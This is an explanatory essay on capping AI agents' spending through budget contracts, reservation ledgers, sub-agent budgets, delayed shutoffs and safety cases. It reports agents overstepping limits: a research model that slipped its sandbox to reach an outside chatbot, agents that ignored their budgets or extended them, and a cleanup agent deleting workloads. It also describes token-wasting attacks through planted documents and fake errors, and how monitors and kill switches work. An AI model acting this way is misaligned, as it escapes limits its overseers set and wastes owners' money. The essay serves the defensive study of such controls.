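*Agent Contracts* describes an agent's job in a contract that lists its inputs, required output, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit, criteria for success and the events that end the job. Each resource has its own limit, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to other software, 10 rounds of work or $5 of outside charges. If the agent reaches any one limit, software outside the agent ends the job, even if the other budgets have not run out.

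The largest experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and a second ran it against tests and either approved it or sent it back. Each pair of agents tried every problem twice, once with a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds.

| | No token limit | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
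| Average rounds | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contracts cut token use by 90%, but the 50,000-token cap probably contributed little, since the average run with a contract used only 7% of that cap. The contracts also allowed fewer rounds and told the agents how much of the budget was left, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Without a contract, token use had a standard deviation of about 73,000, twice the average, so a few very large runs probably account for much of the saving.

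The agents solved 37 of 70 problems with contracts and 42 without. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. The loss from a tight limit was clearer in another experiment, on 50 logic puzzles. Agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, compared with 86% for agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning.

Limits can also help an agent finish a job. In a test on 24 crisis-communication scenarios, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract finished. These experiments measured tokens, success and quality, so they are evidence about R, not H.

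### How far can spending overshoot?

As *Agent Contracts* concedes, its software can't stop a model call midway, so the last calls before the limit can overshoot it.

The size of the overshoot depends on how many calls run at once. Suppose the software starts a new call whenever recorded spending is below B, runs at most k calls at a time, and never makes a call that costs more than m. When the last call starts, recorded spending is below B and at most k calls are running, including the new one. Together they can add at most km, so

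total < B + km.

With a $100 budget, up to 20 calls at once and a maximum of $2 per call, total spending stays below $140. It can reach $139.99 if recorded spending is $99.99 when 20 calls start together and each costs $2.

### Reserving the money first

The company can eliminate the overshoot by setting aside each call's maximum cost before the call starts. Let S be the money already spent and P the money reserved for calls that are still running. The software may start a call with a maximum cost of m only if

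S + P + m ≤ B.

Software can keep an agent's spending within a budget B by reserving money before each call. Let S be the amount already spent, P the amount reserved for calls in progress, and m the most the next call can cost. The software starts the call only if S + P + m is at most B, and then adds m to P. When the call ends, the software moves the actual cost from P to S and releases the rest of the reservation. The check keeps S + P from exceeding B when a call starts, and S + P can't increase when a call ends because the actual cost is at most m, so spending never exceeds B.

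This works only if m is a true maximum and the software checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, two agents could both claim the last $2.

Reservations slow the work down near the end of the budget. In the example, 20 running calls reserve $40, even if each turns out to cost 10 cents. Once the agents have spent $90, only five calls can run at once. But the agents can use almost all of the money, since less than $2 is left when the software refuses the last call.

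In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) build a ledger like this for tokens, to stop attackers from wasting an agent owner's money by planting oversized documents or fake error messages. Before each model call, a gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds the most it will allow for the reply, and reserves the total. For a 20,000-token request with a 4,000-token reply limit, it reserves 24,000 tokens. If the reply takes only 600, the gateway records 20,600 as used and releases the other 3,400.

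Like the system in *Agent Contracts*, the gateway can't stop a call midway. It avoids the overruns that *Agent Contracts* allows by refusing any call whose maximum usage doesn't fit in the remaining budget.

Retries are another way to exceed a budget, because an agent that gets a new allowance after every failure has no real limit. Chen and colleagues give each subtask its ordinary budget only once and reserve a fixed share of the total, which is never refilled, for recovering from failures.

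The system was tested on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle tasks in areas such as airline and telecoms customer service. The comparison agent had the same plan for each task but no token budget. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks when they ran on a Qwen model, and they used almost the same number of tokens.

The budget's benefit depended on the type of attack. When the attacker inserted 512 kilobytes of repetitive text into a tool's output, the comparison agent used 912,800 tokens on average. The budgeted agent used 76.9% fewer, or about 211,000, and its success rate was only 3 percentage points lower. When the attacker kept adding text that stayed in the agent's working context, the budgeted agent used 22.5% fewer tokens at the highest intensity, but success fell from 57% to 43%. When the attacker faked timeout errors, the budgeted agent used just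 5.1% fewer tokens.

With the recovery budget, the budgeted agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks under the three kinds of attack, compared with only 21% to 31% without it. A company that adds a hard stop to its agents without planning how to resume interrupted work may therefore keep spending within its limit but get very few tasks finished.

Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers tokens, and it assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway and that the meter counts correctly. Their threat model excludes external side effects that the system can't observe. The gateway restricts which tools the agent can use for each subtask and checks some effects on business records before passing results on, but those checks happen after the tool has acted. An agent can email a customer's records to the wrong person while staying well within its token budget.

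### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When an agent splits a job among sub-agents, *Agent Contracts* requires that the budgets it hands out add up to no more than its own. To prove that this limits the whole group, the rule also has to include what the agent uses itself. Suppose an agent with budget b uses s and gives its sub-agents budgets b₁ to bₙ, with

s + b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ b.

If every agent in the group follows this rule, the first agent and everything below it use at most b in total, however many levels there are.

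The proof is by induction on the number of levels. An agent with no sub-agents uses s ≤ b, so the claim holds for one level. Now suppose it holds for every group with at most d levels, and take a group with d + 1. Each sub-agent of the first agent heads a group with at most d levels, so sub-agent i's group uses at most bᵢ. The whole group therefore uses at most s + b₁ + … + bₙ, which is at most b.

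For example, an agent with $100 could keep $10 and give three sub-agents $30 each. Each sub-agent could keep $6 and give eight helpers $3 each. The group then has 28 agents, and they can spend at most

$10 + 3 × $6 + 24 × $3 = $100.

*Agent Contracts* tested its rule on 50 research topics. One agent searched for information, a second analysed it and a third wrote a report. Their budgets totalled at most 100,000 tokens. The paper reports no violations in 50 trials, but this result covers the budgets the system assigned, not the tokens the agents used. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it.

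This violates the assumption in the proof's first step that each agent stays within its own limit. *Agent Contracts* recommends keeping 10% to 15% of the total in reserve for coordination and unexpected usage. With a total of 100,000 tokens, a 15% reserve wouldn't cover an overrun of 16,000 if the other agents used their full allowances. Reserving the maximum for each call would prevent the overrun.

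### When the stop comes late

Many budget systems measure spending after it has happened. If an agent spends at most v dollars an hour and the stop takes effect t hours after its spending reaches the budget B, it can spend as much as B + vt dollars in total.

Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis to businesses, lets customers set monthly budgets for agents they build on its platform. Customers can have the system withdraw access when spending reaches the limit. According to Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, the withdrawal can happen up to eight hours late, or up to two hours late if the customer chooses a faster option, and spending can pass the limit in the meantime.

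*Agent Contracts* describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents got stuck in a loop of clarification requests for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill, an average of about $178 an hour. A budget enforced eight hours late would have allowed an overrun of about $1,400, and one enforced two hours late about $360. Either would have prevented most of the loss, but neither would have helped the company whose accounting agent spent about $50,000 in under an hour.

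A meter that records usage late can also miss some usage. For example, if a request starts in Snowflake's CoWork product and then calls an agent, a budget that covers only the agent doesn't count that request. The true total can then exceed B by any amount while the recorded total stays below B.

OpenAI can stop its agents much faster. In November 2026 it announced a system that tracks every research job that runs one of its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Each job has an identifier, and the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission before the model generates output. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI hopes to reduce this maximum to zero.

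At the pace of the cleanup agent that deleted 200 workloads in 90 seconds, 35 seconds is enough for

(200 / 90) × 35 ≈ 78 deletions.

The real number could be higher, because Control Room works by blocking further output from the model. If the agent had already started a script that deleted workloads one after another, the script could keep running without the model.

The 35 seconds also excludes the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and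 a half hours later, more than 250 times Control Room's maximum.

One advantage of Control Room is that it doesn't rely on the job to carry out a shutdown order. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all requests for output. This protects against a broken meter, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that can't safely stop halfway through a task.

Faster detection takes a lot of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. Adding up a bill takes almost no computing, which helps explain why companies find it much easier to enforce a budget than to look for harm.

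### Agents that approve their own overtime

Instead of using all this machinery, a company could tell an agent its budget and ask it to stay within that limit. Ramp, which sells spending controls to businesses, tested this in 2026. The results favour such products, so they deserve some caution, but the experiments are easy to follow.

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes agents that fixed real software bugs with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. The main agent ran on GPT-5.4. Its prompt included a counter of tokens used and remaining, with a warning that the agent would fail the task if it exceeded the budget.

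In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. An agent could take a budget into account without mentioning it, but average spending, the number of steps and the success rate didn't change meaningfully either. Ramp Labs then graded the agents on how few tokens they used, which also had no visible effect. When it gave them a tool for requesting more budget, they never used it in over 5,000 steps.

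Ramp Labs next made the agent choose whether to continue or stop when its tokens ran out. The agent extended its own budget 97% of the time when the prompt presented continuing as the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral.

These percentages partly reflect the design of the experiment. Ramp Labs told the agent to finish the task and gave it no reason to prefer stopping, so continuing was often a sensible reading of its instructions. The gap between 97% and 79% is more worrying, because whether the work justifies more spending shouldn't depend so heavily on the wording of the options.

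Suppose an agent is stuck on an impossible task, each extension gives it another 50,000 tokens, and each decision is independent. If it had a 79% chance of extending its budget at each decision, it would do so about four times on average before stopping. At 97%, it would do so about 32 times and use an extra 1.6 million tokens. Neither case has a maximum number of extensions, so B wouldn't limit R at all.

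*Agent Contracts* also shows agents their remaining budget, but only as a best-effort measure, and relies on outside software to enforce the limit. Its 90% saving doesn't contradict Ramp Labs, because its agents also had fewer rounds. Newer models may take a budget into account more than GPT-5.4 did. But even an agent that always respects its budget in tests could ignore it after a prompt injection.

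Giving the decision to a second model helped only a little. Ramp Labs tested six models on 100 unfinished tasks, half of which would succeed with more tokens. The models received a record of which files the agent had changed and which tests it had run. They made the right decision 49% to 67% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Bad advice from an imaginary colleague reduced their accuracy to between 6% and 52%. All six models were right every time when the prompt gave the probability that each task would succeed, so the difficulty was in judging the work.

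Ramp Labs reports that four of the six models in this test approved more spending in almost every case, but its accuracy rates imply that all six approved it only 53% to 59% of the time. The results on bad advice are probably more reliable, because the effect was large for most models.

A second model can therefore help decide whether the agent should continue, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what the agent uses. The company still needs a maximum that neither the agent nor the model approving its requests can raise.

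### Using a budget in a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to justify a system with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A common format breaks the argument into claims, the evidence for each claim, and the reasoning that connects them. AI companies have begun to use safety cases too. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job at OpenAI that runs an agent must now have an approved safety case.

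A safety case that relies on a budget would need four premises.

| Premise | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The meter counts everything the agent uses | Comparing its records with the providers' bills |
| The ledger never lets the total exceed B | A mathematical proof, and tests with many calls at once |
| The agent can't change or bypass the ledger | Attempts by security testers to get around it |
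| An agent that stays within B does acceptable harm | Depends on what the budget measures |

The first three establish that R ≤ B. Only the second is purely mathematical, but engineers know how to test the other two. The fourth links use to harm, and nobody has proved it for tokens, bytes or most spending. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, the company has verified its specification but lacks a world model that connects it to harm.

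The company could try to support the fourth premise with experience. If it carefully reviews 3,000 sessions that stayed within budget and finds no unacceptable harm, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such sessions are harmful. At 10,000 sessions a month, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 could still mean nearly 10 harmful sessions. The review is useful evidence, but much weaker than a proof. Lee and colleagues note that proxy measures weaken the deductive basis of a safety case and make it rely more on statistics.

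The statistical claim also holds only while new sessions resemble the ones that the company reviewed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on models that another company can update without notice. After an update, the proof about the ledger still holds if the token counts and maximum prices are right, but the 3,000 reviewed sessions may no longer be representative of new ones. Even without an update, an attacker can make new sessions so different that the reviewed ones are no longer relevant.

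A budget becomes much more useful in a safety case when the company also limits the harm of each action. The clinic's $50 cap gave a useless bound of $1 billion because a single email could leak the whole patient list. Suppose the clinic instead lets the agent see only tomorrow's 100 appointments, send one email per appointment, and fill in only a name and a time in a fixed message. If a misdirected reminder does at most $5 of harm, and the harms add up without compounding, the total is at most $500. The budget limits the agent to 100 emails, and the restrictions on data and wording make the $5 figure plausible.

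The $5 is still an assumption, and the clinic would have to examine it. A reminder sent to the wrong address will usually cause mild embarrassment or a missed appointment, but it could also tell a violent former partner where a patient will be the next day. The clinic could leave its name and location out of the message, or send reminders only to addresses that patients have recently confirmed. It would have to decide whether that is enough from what it knows about its patients.
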